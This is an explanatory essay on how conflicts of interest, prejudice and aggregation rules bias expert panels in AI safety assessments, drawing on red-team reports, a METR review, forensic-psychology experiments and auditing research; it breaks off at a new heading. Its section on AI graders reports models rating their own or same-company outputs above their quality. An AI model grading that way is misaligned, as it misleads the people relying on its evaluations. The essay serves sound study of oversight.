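# Biased members of expert panels and the validity of AI safety assessments

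## Expert panels in AI safety assessment and the ways a member can be biased

An AI safety assessment is an attempt to find out how much harm an AI model could do and how well its developer, the company that built it, has guarded against that harm. Much of the work is automated; for example, a program can score a model's answers to a few hundred virology questions against a key. But many of the most important questions have no answer key, such as whether a chatbot would get a trained chemist past the hard step in making a weapon, or whether a developer's argument for releasing its model is sound. For these, developers and outside bodies rely on experts. A panel is a group of experts whose separate or joint judgements produce one assessment, and each expert in the group is a member.

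These judgements can matter a great deal. Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos 5.1 to a small set of vetted organisations in September 2026. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the public evidence on the model, found that most of Anthropic's finding on the risk of novel chemical and biological weapons depends on how the model performed with human testers. If one of those testers is biased, whether by money or conviction, that bias can affect the published conclusion.

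### Three kinds of panel

A red team is a group that deliberately attacks a model to find harmful or unsafe behaviour. Anthropic describes one in the system card for Mythos 5.1 (a system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model). Specialists in chemical and biological defence, virology and biosecurity used the model to develop catastrophic scenarios, generally in a version without the usual safeguards. They then rated their own scenarios for uplift and feasibility. The uplift scale runs from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The feasibility scale runs from 0 (fundamental errors in several steps) to 3 (a plan that a motivated expert could carry out largely as written). Two of the chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, which is a 3 for uplift. A third found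 it a very weak assistant and gave it 0. The biologists' median was 2. Because each expert both develops a scenario with the model and rates it, the same person can make a half-hearted attempt and then give the result a low rating.

Members of a scoring panel only grade work that other people produced with the model. For the same system card, five biologists with PhDs, paired with specialists in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an invented crop fungus. Two of the five teams included a plant pathologist. Independent graders scored all five plans on several measures, including innovation. The teams with a plant pathologist came out slightly ahead, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the others, and the best team without one beat one of these two teams on every measure. Anthropic concluded that the model largely closes the gap in expertise,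 at least for this task. That conclusion depends on the graders' ability to spot subtle errors, because graders who missed such errors in the plans of teams without a plant pathologist would also have found the plans hard to tell apart.

Members of a review team read the developer's written case that a model is safe enough and judge whether the evidence supports it, without testing the model themselves. The best-documented recent example comes from METR, a nonprofit third-party evaluator (an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety claims).

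### One review from start to finish

A section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The model had maxed out most of the automated tests, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, in effect a small panel. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes what happened next in enough detail to show where individual judgement was involved.

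Bias first entered through the choice of members. On 6 March a small team within METR received Anthropic's non-public material and a shared channel for talking to Anthropic's staff. The choice of members determines what a team is able to question. Anthropic had treated AI research as an early warning for automation in other sciences, and the reviewers did not examine that claim closely because they lacked expertise in areas such as weapons and cybersecurity. Sometimes the developer helps choose the members. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the outside evaluation teams it is now embedding in the company.

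The team then chose five claims to rate, to represent the main pillars of the argument. It did not review the report's chemical and biological sections, or whether Anthropic was right to keep the non-public evidence out of the report.

A red team has much more freedom to choose what to test at this stage. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the threat model (the description of who might misuse a system, how, and with what result) determines both which attacks are allowed and which outputs count as harmful. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six red-teaming exercises. Crowdworkers short of time kept returning to easy attacks, while hand-picked experts chose other risks and explored them in more depth. The developer can also decide not to convene a panel. In July 2026, Anthropic ran only automated chemical and biological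 tests on Claude Opus 5, on the ground that the model did not go beyond an earlier one. When an outside evaluator runs the tests, control can be shared. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests in which SecureBio's own biologists probed the model by hand. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio made the final decisions about method.

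The METR team then rated how adequate the information behind each claim was, how rigorous the analysis was, and how far the team agreed with the claim. It graded each problem as minor, significant or critical, and reserved "critical" for problems severe enough to affect the report's key conclusion. It graded the survey's small size as minor. It graded the answer options as significant because, when the survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, the lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", which the form defined as a chance under 50%. The team graded no problem as critical, but wrote that without outside evidence, such as its own tests and the model's months of public use, it would probably have asked for much more information and used that grade if the answers fell short. The grade therefore depended on what else the members knew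 and how much weight they gave it, and another equally competent team might have graded differently.

The reviewers also had to choose how to present their findings. They agreed that the risk was very low but held that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this, and the summary includes both statements. A member friendlier to Anthropic could have led with the agreement and put the criticism of the evidence in an appendix without writing anything false. Anthropic saw a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April.

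The last choice was what to leave out. Five of the 16 employees at first gave an answer other than the lowest one. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of them had never directly answered the question. METR listed this as a significant issue in its original review, then dropped it from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. METR published both versions on 8 May and told readers to start with the original (METR, 2026). If METR had published only the update, few people would have learned of the miscount. Anthropic could also veto publication while the process was still a pilot, but it let the review appear without redactions.

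### Bias, noise and close agreement

Those follow-up messages illustrate the difference between noise and bias. When 16 people answer a hard question, some will guess too high and others too low. Errors with no consistent direction are noise, while bias is a systematic shift in one direction. Anthropic went back only to the people whose answers implied more risk, so even if every member was honest, any change of mind was far more likely to lower the panel's estimate than to raise it. The METR reviewers made this objection but rated it minor. They said they had no reason to expect strong pressure on those five, though they had seen only summaries of the exchanges.

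Members also differ in severity, a general tendency to score harshly or leniently whoever is on the table. A simple way to write one member's score is:

score = right score + severity + bias towards this developer + noise

A severe member also errs in one direction, but does so for every developer. Rating every model one point too dangerous leaves their order correct, whereas rating only one company's model a point too safe can change it. It is impossible to tell from scores for only one developer whether a member's error is specific to that developer or applies to all of them.

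Reliability is how far repeated or parallel judgements of the same thing agree. Validity is how far the assessment measures the risk it claims to measure. Reliability shouldn't be taken as a sign of validity, though it often is. In an invented example that shows why, two panels of three members rate the same four scenarios for uplift on the 0 to 4 scale, and the correct scores are known.

| Scenario | Right score | Panel A | Panel B |
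|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2, 2, 2 | 4, 2, 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 3, 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2, 2, 1 | 3, 4, 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3, 3, 3 | 4, 3, 4 |
| Average | 3.0 | 1.9 | 2.9 |

Comparing the members two at a time on each scenario gives 12 pairs of scores per panel. Ten of the 12 match exactly in Panel A, but only one does in Panel B. Panel A is far better by any ordinary measure of agreement, yet it is wrong by about a full point because all its members are biased in the same direction. Panel B's errors mostly cancel out. If the developer had promised stronger safeguards for any average above 2.5, Panel A would have let the model through without them. Adding more members like these would reduce the noise in Panel B but would not correct the bias in Panel A.

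A real assessment has no correct scores to check against, so close agreement is a tempting substitute. In the employee survey, 15 of the 16 respondents were in the same box after the follow-ups. But that box covered everything from no chance to just under even odds, so their agreement left the size of the risk almost entirely open. The form was at fault here, and perfectly impartial employees would have produced the same result.

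Disagreement is no easier to interpret than agreement. The chemist who gave Mythos 5.1 a 0 may be prejudiced, may judge machines harshly, or may have been given a scenario that the model handled unusually badly. That chemist may also be the only one of the three who noticed that the model's advice was wrong. Anthropic reports that users who know how to challenge the model catch its errors more often, while others carry them forward, so the member who disagrees is sometimes the best judge.

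### Interests, prejudices and strong opinions

A conflict of interest is a financial, career or personal tie that gives a panel member a stake in the result, whether or not it sways them. A prejudice is a view of the developer, the model or the risk that a member holds before seeing the evidence and does not revise as the evidence warrants. A contract or share certificate can prove a conflict of interest, but no document can settle whether a member is prejudiced, because prejudice lies in how they reason.

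A virologist who owns shares in the developer whose model she is rating has a conflict of interest from the start, even if every score she gives is right. Any bias would probably lower her risk ratings, since a finding of high risk could delay a release and cost her money. Actual ties are often less clear-cut. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1, a voluntary standard for independent evaluations, leaves gaps, using the hypothetical case of an evaluator whose sister owns the shares and who receives a job offer from the developer halfway through the evaluation. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, METR has disclosed that some staff on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with people at AI companies, and that its access to unreleased models gives it a reason to stay on good terms with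 the companies.

A member who works for a rival developer also has a conflict of interest, but its direction is hard to guess. A harsh report would hurt a competitor, but it would also set a standard that his employer's next model has to meet, which gives him a reason to be lenient. An observer who knows only that he has a stake can't tell which way to correct his scores.

The third member is a biologist with no shares and no job at stake who has said in public that AI-assisted weapons are a fantasy. The analysis is the same if she has said they will kill millions. Her statement alone shows neither a conflict of interest nor a prejudice. She may have reached her view by studying the evidence for years, which would be a reason to want her on the panel. The test is whether she can name a result that would change her mind, and whether she does change it when that result turns up. It would also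 help to know whether she would give the same transcript the same score under another developer's name. If her scores stay the same whatever the model does, she is prejudiced. If she also earns her living from books and lectures arguing her view, she has a conflict of interest as well.

METR's review of Anthropic's report contains a strong, well-founded opinion. The METR team was already sceptical that people can judge how much AI affects their own work when it considered the employee survey, and it cited METR's earlier randomised trials with software developers as the reason. It still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, because other evidence supported that conclusion. An outsider can follow and dispute each step of this reasoning.

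A panel that excluded everyone with ties or firm views would soon run short of people. In an NPR interview, an advocate of independent evaluation estimated that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, a safety engineer who has worked on AI evaluations for the British government, also told NPR that people with the necessary expertise have probably come into contact with AI companies during their careers.

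### Why much of the evidence comes from other fields

Direct experiments on bias in AI safety panels are scarce. A good experiment would give the same evidence to many panels, add a member with a known stake in the outcome to some of them at random, and compare the results with a correct answer. This is difficult because there are few experts and there may be no correct answer until someone tries to cause the harm.

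The records are also sparse. Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises, and the organisers of only three published any specific examples of the harmful behaviour they had found. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe that outsiders rarely see the contracts behind assessments that use non-public information, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. They draw lessons from industries with older systems of outside scrutiny.

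The same approach makes sense for studying bias. Committees that advise drug regulators put members' financial ties and votes on record. Sports federations keep each judge's marks over thousands of performances. Researchers can give a forensic examiner the same fingerprint twice with different information about the case, or re-measure a factory's emissions after an auditor has passed them. Grant reviewers score many proposals, and several reviewers often score the same one.

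The results apply to some kinds of panel better than to others. A scoring panel that grades finished plans is fairly similar to a grant committee, and a review team has a lot in common with an audit. A red team is the hardest to match. Two skating judges watch the same skater, but two red-teamers may never see the same output, and one who stops probing early leaves no biased score to detect.

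## How a conflict of interest or a prejudice changes one expert's judgement

Some American states can confine a sex offender after his prison sentence ends if a court finds him still dangerous. The prosecution and the defence often each hire a psychologist for these hearings, and both psychologists score the offender on the same standard risk instruments. Daniel Murrie and colleagues collected scores from 23 such trials in Texas and found that the prosecution's experts had given higher scores than the defence's. *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (Short, 2024) puts the gap at slightly more than one standard deviation (the typical spread of the scores). Records of real cases can't show whether lawyers picked experts who already leaned their way or the experts started to lean once a side had hired them. The votes of drug-committee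 members with ties to a company raise the same difficulty, since companies may seek out advisers who already like their products.

### An experiment with hired experts

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, randomly assigned each expert to a side. They offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists a free two-day course in two risk-assessment tools if they would come back and score case files for $100 each. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, 118 people signed up and 108 returned three weeks later. Each spent about 15 minutes with a retired lawyer, who claimed to represent the prosecution to half of them and the defence to the other half.

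*Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe* (2013), an article on the blog of the advocacy group RSOL Wisconsin, includes some of his script. He told the defence group that not every sex offender poses a high risk, and told the prosecution group that the offenders it brings to trial are more likely than others to reoffend. He hinted to both groups that more work might follow. The experts then scored the same files from real past cases. Four guessed the truth, and the researchers discarded their scores.

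To use the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which runs to 40 points, an expert has to judge character, for example whether the offender is glib or superficially charming. But the Static-99R, which runs to 12 points, relies mostly on recorded facts such as age and past convictions.

| | PCL-R | Static-99R |
|---|---|---|
| What the expert mainly assesses | Character and behaviour | Recorded facts |
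| Gap between the two sides (d) | 0.55 to 0.85 | 0.14 to 0.42 |
| Chance that the prosecution's expert scores higher | 65% to 73% | 54% to 62% |

The effect size d is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. The bottom row converts d into the chance that a randomly chosen prosecution expert scores an offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert, assuming scores follow a bell curve. Without bias, the chance would be 50%. On the PCL-R, the gap was about three points in each of the three main cases. The fourth offender, whom the researchers included as a check, was so low in psychopathy that the defence experts had little room to give a lower score. According to Short, none of the gaps on the Static-99R was statistically significant, but the article on RSOL Wisconsin's blog says that one of the four was.

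Pacific Standard also reports that in 29% of all possible pairings, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher on the PCL-R than the defence's expert did. The instrument's published error predicts such a gap in fewer than 3% of pairings, but these experts disagreed far more than that error suggests. On one case, the prosecution group's scores alone ran from about 12 to 35. A three-point gap and a d of about 0.7 imply a typical spread of just over four points, so about one pair in six would show a gap of more than six points in the prosecution's direction even if nobody were biased. By this estimate, the bias from a 15-minute conversation roughly doubled the number of such pairs, which is still a large effect.

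Bias affected the Static-99R less than the PCL-R, probably because the Static-99R leaves less to the expert's discretion. The 0 to 4 scale that Anthropic's red-teamers used to rate uplift is more like the PCL-R, because the rater has to decide whether an answer contains a rare insight or only sounds like it does. Checking whether a plan includes a required step is more like the Static-99R, so a biased panel member has less opportunity to distort the result.

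The experiment had no neutral group, so it can't show which side's judgement shifted. It also can't show why, because the experts heard which side they were on, listened to a lawyer's pitch and got a hint of future work all at once, and any of these could have caused the shift. A paid member of an AI panel may well face all three influences through a contract, a briefing from the developer and the prospect of another contract, but a declaration form would probably list only the current contract.

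Not every expert leaned towards the side that hired them. The researchers tested whether experience, speciality, attitude to sex offenders or other traits distinguished the biased experts, and found none that did. If the same is true of AI panels, an organiser could not prevent this kind of bias by choosing more experienced people.

### From the first attack to the final wording

Murrie's experts all read the same files, whereas a red-teamer produces much of the evidence. A conflict of interest or a prejudice can therefore affect the result of a red-teamer's assessment before any scoring begins.

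A conflict of interest or a prejudice first affects which attacks an expert chooses. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who design or evaluate collections of prompts meant to provoke failures. The interviewees' academic backgrounds shaped whether they saw the work as open-ended exploration or as sorting outputs into categories. This difference in training needn't be a bias, but a prejudice can also influence which attacks an expert tries. A chemist who is sure that models are useless for practical laboratory work may ask two questions about it and move on, so she will have no transcripts with evidence against her view.

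When a panel member stops testing matters just as much. Suppose an attack works one time in ten, independently on each attempt. A member who gives up after five attempts has a 41% chance of seeing it work at least once (1 − 0.9⁵). After 20 attempts the chance is 88%. Someone who hopes the model is safe will find it natural to stop early, because a string of refusals already seems to confirm that it is. Someone who expects danger may blame the same refusals on poor prompting and keep going. Both can truthfully report what they saw, but unless they also report the number of attempts, a reader can't tell how much of the difference between their results comes from the model.

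Ambiguous evidence also leaves more room for bias. Short describes an experiment by McAuliff and Arter (2016), who asked 25 experts to assess a police interview with a child and told them that either the prosecution or the defence had hired them. The experts favoured their own side most when the interview was not blatantly flawed. A plausible reason is that an obviously bad interview leaves little to interpret. By the same logic, experts should show little bias when a model refuses everything or gives a working recipe, and more when it gives a plausible plan with one doubtful step.

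A recent German experiment suggests that bias can change which evidence experts find most compelling, with little effect on their overall rating. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026), 159 psychologists and psychology students assessed a deliberately ambiguous case of alleged child abuse. Each participant first read a letter of instruction from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. Their ratings of the allegation's credibility did not differ reliably between the groups (p = 0.060). The researchers also scored the evidence each participant had called most compelling, from −1 if it all favoured the defence to +1 if it all favoured the alleged victim. The defence group averaged 0.19 lower than the group instructed by the alleged victim's lawyer.

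This evidence is thin. The result only just reached significance (p = 0.047), and the sample was smaller than planned because many volunteers failed a basic knowledge test. Two earlier teams used one shared set of letters and case materials, but only one of them produced the bias. If the finding is right, though, checking members' final scores would miss some of the bias, and the skewed reasons would still reach whoever writes the report.

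A panel member also has to decide which side of a threshold a result falls on. On the PCL-R, a checklist for assessing psychopathy, the usual threshold for serious concern is 30, so a few points can decide which side an offender falls on. A small difference in scoring can likewise decide whether an AI model is judged to give "some help" or "serious help" in building a weapon. A member who always resolves doubt between two adjacent scores in the developer's favour never gives a score that looks unreasonable. But if the developer tightens its safeguards only above the threshold, those small decisions could determine whether it tightens them at all.

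An expert can score an offender accurately and still report the score in a biased way. Chevalier and colleagues studied how experts report Static-99R results, including which comparison group they use for an offender (summarised by Palo Alto University in *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation*). The experts' reporting varied with the side that usually hired them. So although Static-99R scores showed the least bias in Murrie's experiment, bias could still affect how experts report them. However, the experts in Chevalier's study were not randomly assigned to sides and may have chosen clients who suited their views. In an AI assessment, an expert could likewise truthfully summarise the same five transcripts as "we found no serious uplift" or "we could not rule out serious uplift".

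### Why an honest member may not notice

A member can go through all these steps in a biased way without lying. Psychologists call the tendency to accept evidence for a welcome conclusion easily, and to look hard for faults in evidence against it, motivated reasoning. The person doing this usually feels fair, because each objection they raise may be reasonable. They can't easily see the objections they would have raised if the result had gone the other way.

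People also notice bias in others more readily than in themselves, a pattern known as the bias blind spot. After their experiment, Murrie's team surveyed the experts who had taken part. According to the project report reproduced on Grantome, all of them agreed that experts favouring their own side was a problem in the field, but most thought themselves relatively free of it. Public-sector clinicians thought private practitioners were the most vulnerable, and older clinicians thought younger ones were. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* notes that forensic evaluators in other surveys named willpower and introspection as remedies. These don't help much when evaluators mistake their bias for good judgement.

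Experts with a conflict of interest may be unaware of their bias, or they may just not admit it. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) compared what people said publicly with what they judged privately when they had a clear incentive to be objective. An affiliation with an interested party influenced both, and the two were consistent. People who were only misstating their views to support their side should have stopped in private, so the researchers concluded that the participants believed their own biased assessments.

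Telling experts to be impartial may not help much. Short gave 38 people a police interrogation transcript and material from a defence team, and some of them also read a description of an expert witness's duty to the court. Reading the description did not reduce their lean towards the defence, though a study this small could easily miss a modest benefit.

### The auditors who went along

The fullest account of how a conflict of interest gradually changes an expert's judgement over a career comes from accounting. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) tried to explain why auditors had approved the books of companies such as Enron. They argued that deliberate corruption is probably the exception, and that most auditors give way to a gradual build-up of pressures they don't notice, which they call moral seduction. Economists had mostly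 treated independence as a choice between doing an honest audit and colluding with the client.

The pressures on an auditor come from how the work is arranged. The company under audit hires and can fire its auditor, may buy other services from the same firm, and often recruits the firm's staff. Moore and colleagues describe several psychological mechanisms that operate within this arrangement, one of which is that people are more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves. An auditor is always the one approving, since the client writes the accounts and the auditor only says whether they pass. A review team reading a developer's safety case is in much the same position.

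Small concessions can also escalate. In an example from Moore and colleagues, an auditor approves a borderline practice in the first year. In the second year the client goes slightly beyond what the rules allow, and objecting would mean admitting that last year's approval was a mistake. By the fourth year the auditor is helping to hide the problem. An AI safety reviewer who has accepted a weak argument for one model faces a milder version of this pressure when the developer offers the same argument for a more capable model.

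The AI field has similar arrangements. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) states that developers largely control who does the testing and who pays, and that outside evaluations usually happen because a developer has invited or commissioned them. Any evaluator that hopes for another invitation therefore has the same reason as METR to stay on good terms with developers.

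Nelson objected to Moore and colleagues' account, arguing that the auditing profession deserved more trust and that reformers should collect more data first. Moore and colleagues' 2006 paper gives him some support. They concede that there is only indirect evidence that the power to hire and fire auditors lowers the quality of audits, and they cite studies on both sides of whether large consulting fees bias auditors. Audit firms also have reputations to protect and lawsuits to fear, which should push them towards honesty. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* that doing nothing was riskier than reform, and that the industry had used arguments like Nelson's to defend the existing system.

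That reply is about policy and doesn't settle the question of fact. Murrie's experiment, seven years later, partly settles it by showing that trained professionals changed their judgements after one short meeting with a pretend employer. But the experiment lasted only a day, and the slide from a borderline approval to a cover-up over several years remains a plausible hypothesis, as Moore and colleagues present it.

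Fines and the threat of exposure can deter a reviewer who knowingly skews her scores, but they do much less to deter one who is unconsciously biased and believes her scores are right. Investigators will also find no incriminating emails from the second reviewer, because she wasn't knowingly doing anything wrong.

### Prejudice and honest disagreement

Prejudice can affect an assessment before a member joins the panel. In *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, Neal (2016) asked 206 American forensic psychologists whether they would take on death-penalty cases and for whom, and measured their support for the death penalty on a scale from 1 to 9. The 140 who would work for anyone averaged 3.3, and the 42 who would refuse all such work averaged 2.7. The 18 who would work for the defence but not the prosecution averaged 2.0, and nobody would work only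 for the prosecution.

The psychologists willing to work for the prosecution were, on average, more supportive of the death penalty than their profession as a whole, though most still leaned against it. Neal measured their willingness to take cases, not the quality of their work, so all of them may have been scrupulously fair. But a developer that invites outside biologists to test its model may face the same kind of selection. The biologists who most distrust the company may decline, as may those who think the risk is imaginary.

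A rater's attitudes can also partly predict the scores they give. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked politically and demographically varied Americans to rate social media posts for toxicity. Participants who were more conservative, or who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. The researchers did not assign beliefs at random, so something else about these people may explain the differences in their ratings.

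Two panel members could score the same answer differently for years without either being biased or mistaken, if they had learned different definitions of harm. The people who build tests for harmful output don't agree on a definition. In a comparison by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, harm in one well-known collection of prompts means whatever human raters judge harmful, in a second whatever breaks the model's safety rules, and in a third whatever falls into a fixed list of categories such as violence, hate and self-harm.

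Panel members can disagree about facts or about how much risk is acceptable. Whether a synthesis route would work is a factual question, and a chemist who keeps getting such questions wrong in the same direction is biased, however sincere she is. Two chemists may instead agree on what the model did but disagree about how much help is too much. No experiment can settle that disagreement, and averaging their scores would hide it.

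Someone who has been the target of racist abuse may recognise a coded insult that other raters miss, in which case their different score is better informed. A rater who marks an innocuous post as toxic because of its dialect is mistaken under any written standard, since dialect breaks no safety rule and fits no category of harm. The post would count as harmful only if harm were defined as whatever the raters judge to be harmful. If a panel member's background predicts their scores, that is a reason to examine their reasoning, but it doesn't show whose scores are wrong.

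### AI models as graders

Developers increasingly use AI models to grade other models' output, because no group of experts could read it all. These scores can still be biased, even though a model has no shares or career to protect.

The best-known example is self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from other sources. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could distinguish their own text from that of other models and people more often than chance. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own text better, self-preference rose along with that ability. This suggests that removing the author's name may not be enough to blind an AI grader.

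A model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated justified preference from bias by using mathematics, factual and coding questions with checkable answers. Much of the self-preference of capable models was justified. But when a strong model got a question wrong, it was especially prone to favour its own answer. Having the grader reason at length before deciding reduced this bias. Most of the safety questions that need expert panels have no answer key, so this method cannot be used on them.

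*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) compared nine AI graders with human experts on more than 5,000 answers. Some of the graders, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored their own answers higher than their quality justified, and did the same for answers from other models made by the same company. Developers have since replaced both models several times, so the size of the effect may be quite different in today's graders.

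Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) found in *Replacing Judges with Juries* that a panel of smaller models from different companies graded better than one large model and showed less favouritism. This works as long as the models have different biases. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that AI graders favour models that make mistakes similar to their own, and that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models improve. A mixed panel can therefore cancel out favouritism towards any one company's models but still miss an error that all its members share.

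According to figures Anthropic published in September 2026 from its index of research automation, the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic disclosed that its own models made the ratings. Self-preference might lead them to give Claude too much credit, but the experiments above mostly tested the grading of answers, which is a different task from judging who led a piece of work. If the graders were equally generous in both months, their bias alone could not explain such a steep rise. If a newer model did the later grading, part of the rise could come from the change of grader.

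## How much one biased member moves the panel's result

The three chemists who tested Mythos 5.1 rated its uplift at 3, 3 and 0. The average rating is 2, and the median (the middle rating in order of size) is 3. If the chemist who gave the 0 was biased, the effect on the panel's result depends heavily on whether the report uses the average or the median.

### Averages and medians

If a panel's result is the mean of its n members' scores, a bias of b points in one member adds b to the total and moves the mean by b/n. A member who scores five points too low lowers the mean by one point on a panel of five and by a quarter of a point on a panel of 20.

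Whether such a shift matters depends on how close the panel's result is to a threshold. Say five members score a model's help with a dangerous task from 0 to 10, and the developer treats a result of 5.5 or more as dangerous. Four give 6, 6, 5 and 7. A fair fifth member would give 6, but a biased one gives 1.

| Rule | Fair fifth member gives 6 | Biased fifth member gives 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.0 (dangerous) | 5.0 (not dangerous) |
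| Median | 6 (dangerous) | 6 (dangerous) |
| Mean without the highest and lowest score | 6.0 (dangerous) | 5.67 (dangerous) |

A score of 1 would look odd beside the others, but a 3 also clears the model, by bringing the mean down to 5.4. Adding members would help, but if the fair mean is 6.0 and one member scores five points too low, the panel needs ten members to keep the mean at 5.5.

Dropping the highest and lowest scores removes the biased member's 1 but not all of its effect. If the fifth member were fair, the 5 would be the lowest score and would be dropped. Because the 1 is dropped instead, the 5 stays in the average.

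The median didn't move in this example, but that was partly luck. On a panel of five, the median always falls within the range of the other four members' two middle scores, whatever the fifth member does. Here both of those scores were 6. Suppose instead that the other four give 4, 5, 6 and 7. With a fair 6 from the fifth member the median is 6, and with a biased 1 it is 5, so the verdict flips. The other two rules also fail, as the mean falls from 5.6 to 4.6 and the mean without the extremes falls from 5.67 to 5.0. The biased member could even flip the median by giving 5 instead of 6, and few people would question a difference of one point.

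Statisticians compare rules like these by their breakdown point, the smallest share of the scores that someone would need to control to move the result as far as they liked if the scale had no limits. For the mean, one score is enough, which is 20% of a five-member panel and 5% of a panel of 20. On a five-member panel, it takes two scores if the highest and lowest are dropped before averaging, and three for the median. On large panels, the median's breakdown point is about 50%.

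Real scales have ends, so on a 0 to 10 scale one member of five can move the mean by at most two points, by switching from one end to the other. The breakdown point is also a poor guide to close calls. It takes three of five members to set the median to any value they choose, but one was enough to change the verdict in the example with 4, 5, 6 and 7.

The median also has a drawback, because it limits the influence of any outlying score, including a correct one. Suppose four members who know little chemistry score a model 5, 5, 4 and 5, while the only chemistry specialist spots a serious problem and gives the model a 9. The mean is 5.6, so the model counts as dangerous, but the median is 5, so it passes.

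### Votes, vetoes and the worst finding

Many panels vote instead of averaging. If each member votes "dangerous" for a score of 5.5 or more, a majority vote among an odd number of members gives the same verdict as the median, because the median reaches 5.5 exactly when more than half the scores do. One biased vote on a panel of five can change the result only when the other four members are split two against two. If each of the four independently has a 50% chance of voting "dangerous", they split evenly 37.5% of the time. If each has a 90% chance, they do so about 5% of the time.

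If a panel requires unanimity, a biased member's influence depends heavily on which verdict must be unanimous. A lenient member can single-handedly block a finding of "dangerous" if all five must agree to it, and an alarmist can do the same to a clearance. Requiring all five to agree on clearance is the same as letting the worst finding count, since one vote of "dangerous" is enough.

The table below shows how often each rule gives the wrong verdict if a fair member is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, a lenient member always votes "safe", and an alarmist always votes "dangerous".

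| Rule for calling a model dangerous | Dangerous model passes, five fair members | Same, with one lenient member | Safe model fails, five fair members | Same, with one alarmist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 6% | 18% | 6% | 18% |
| All five must agree | 67% | 100% | 0.03% | 0.2% |
| One is enough | 0.03% | 0.2% | 67% | 100% |

Under majority voting, one biased member, whether lenient or alarmist, triples the rate of one kind of error and roughly halves the rate of the other. If the panel instead adopts its most severe member's finding, a lenient member poses almost no danger, but an alarmist can decide the result alone. Reviewers paid by the developer are more likely to be lenient than alarmist, which is an argument for using the second rule when they sit on the panel.

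But under this rule, the panel fails a safe model two times in three even when nobody is biased. The rule is workable only if the panel checks a lone finding of danger before acting on it. METR's "critical" grade worked similarly. One critical problem would have been enough, but whoever found it would have had to explain it to colleagues.

### When a red-teamer keeps quiet

Members of a red team usually attack the model separately, and the report lists whatever any of them found. There is no average for a lenient member to lower, but that member can still shorten the list by stopping early or leaving a finding out of the write-up.

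Suppose each of five members has a 0.3 chance of finding a certain flaw, independently of the others. All five miss it with probability 0.7⁵, or 17%. If one member keeps quiet about any flaws they find, the team misses it with probability 0.7⁴, or 24%. In a model with ten such flaws, the team would miss 2.4 on average instead of 1.7, since the other four members would find most of the flaws that the quiet member didn't report.

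The other members can't make up for a quiet member who is the only one with the right skill. Say the flaw is in a step of virus production that one virologist has an 80% chance of spotting, while each of the other four members has a 2% chance. The full team misses it 18% of the time, nearly the same as the team in the previous example. If the virologist stays silent, the team misses it 92% of the time. The two teams look the same from outside, because each has five experts, about the same chance of success when everyone reports, and one member who reports nothing. The size of a red team is therefore a bad guide to how much one member's silence would raise the chance of missing a flaw.

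A red team can deal with an alarmist more easily than with a member who plays down risks. Someone who claims to have found a dangerous answer can produce the transcript, and another expert can read it and try the attack again. When a member finds nothing, or claims to have found nothing, there may be no transcript to check. If a scoring panel later rates the answers that the red team collected, its members can't score an answer that nobody recorded, whether they combine their ratings by mean, median or vote.

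The 17% also depends on the members searching independently. If all five learned their attacks from the same course, they may all find the flaw or all miss it. If their results always matched, the team would miss it 70% of the time, the same as one person working alone.

### Errors that members share

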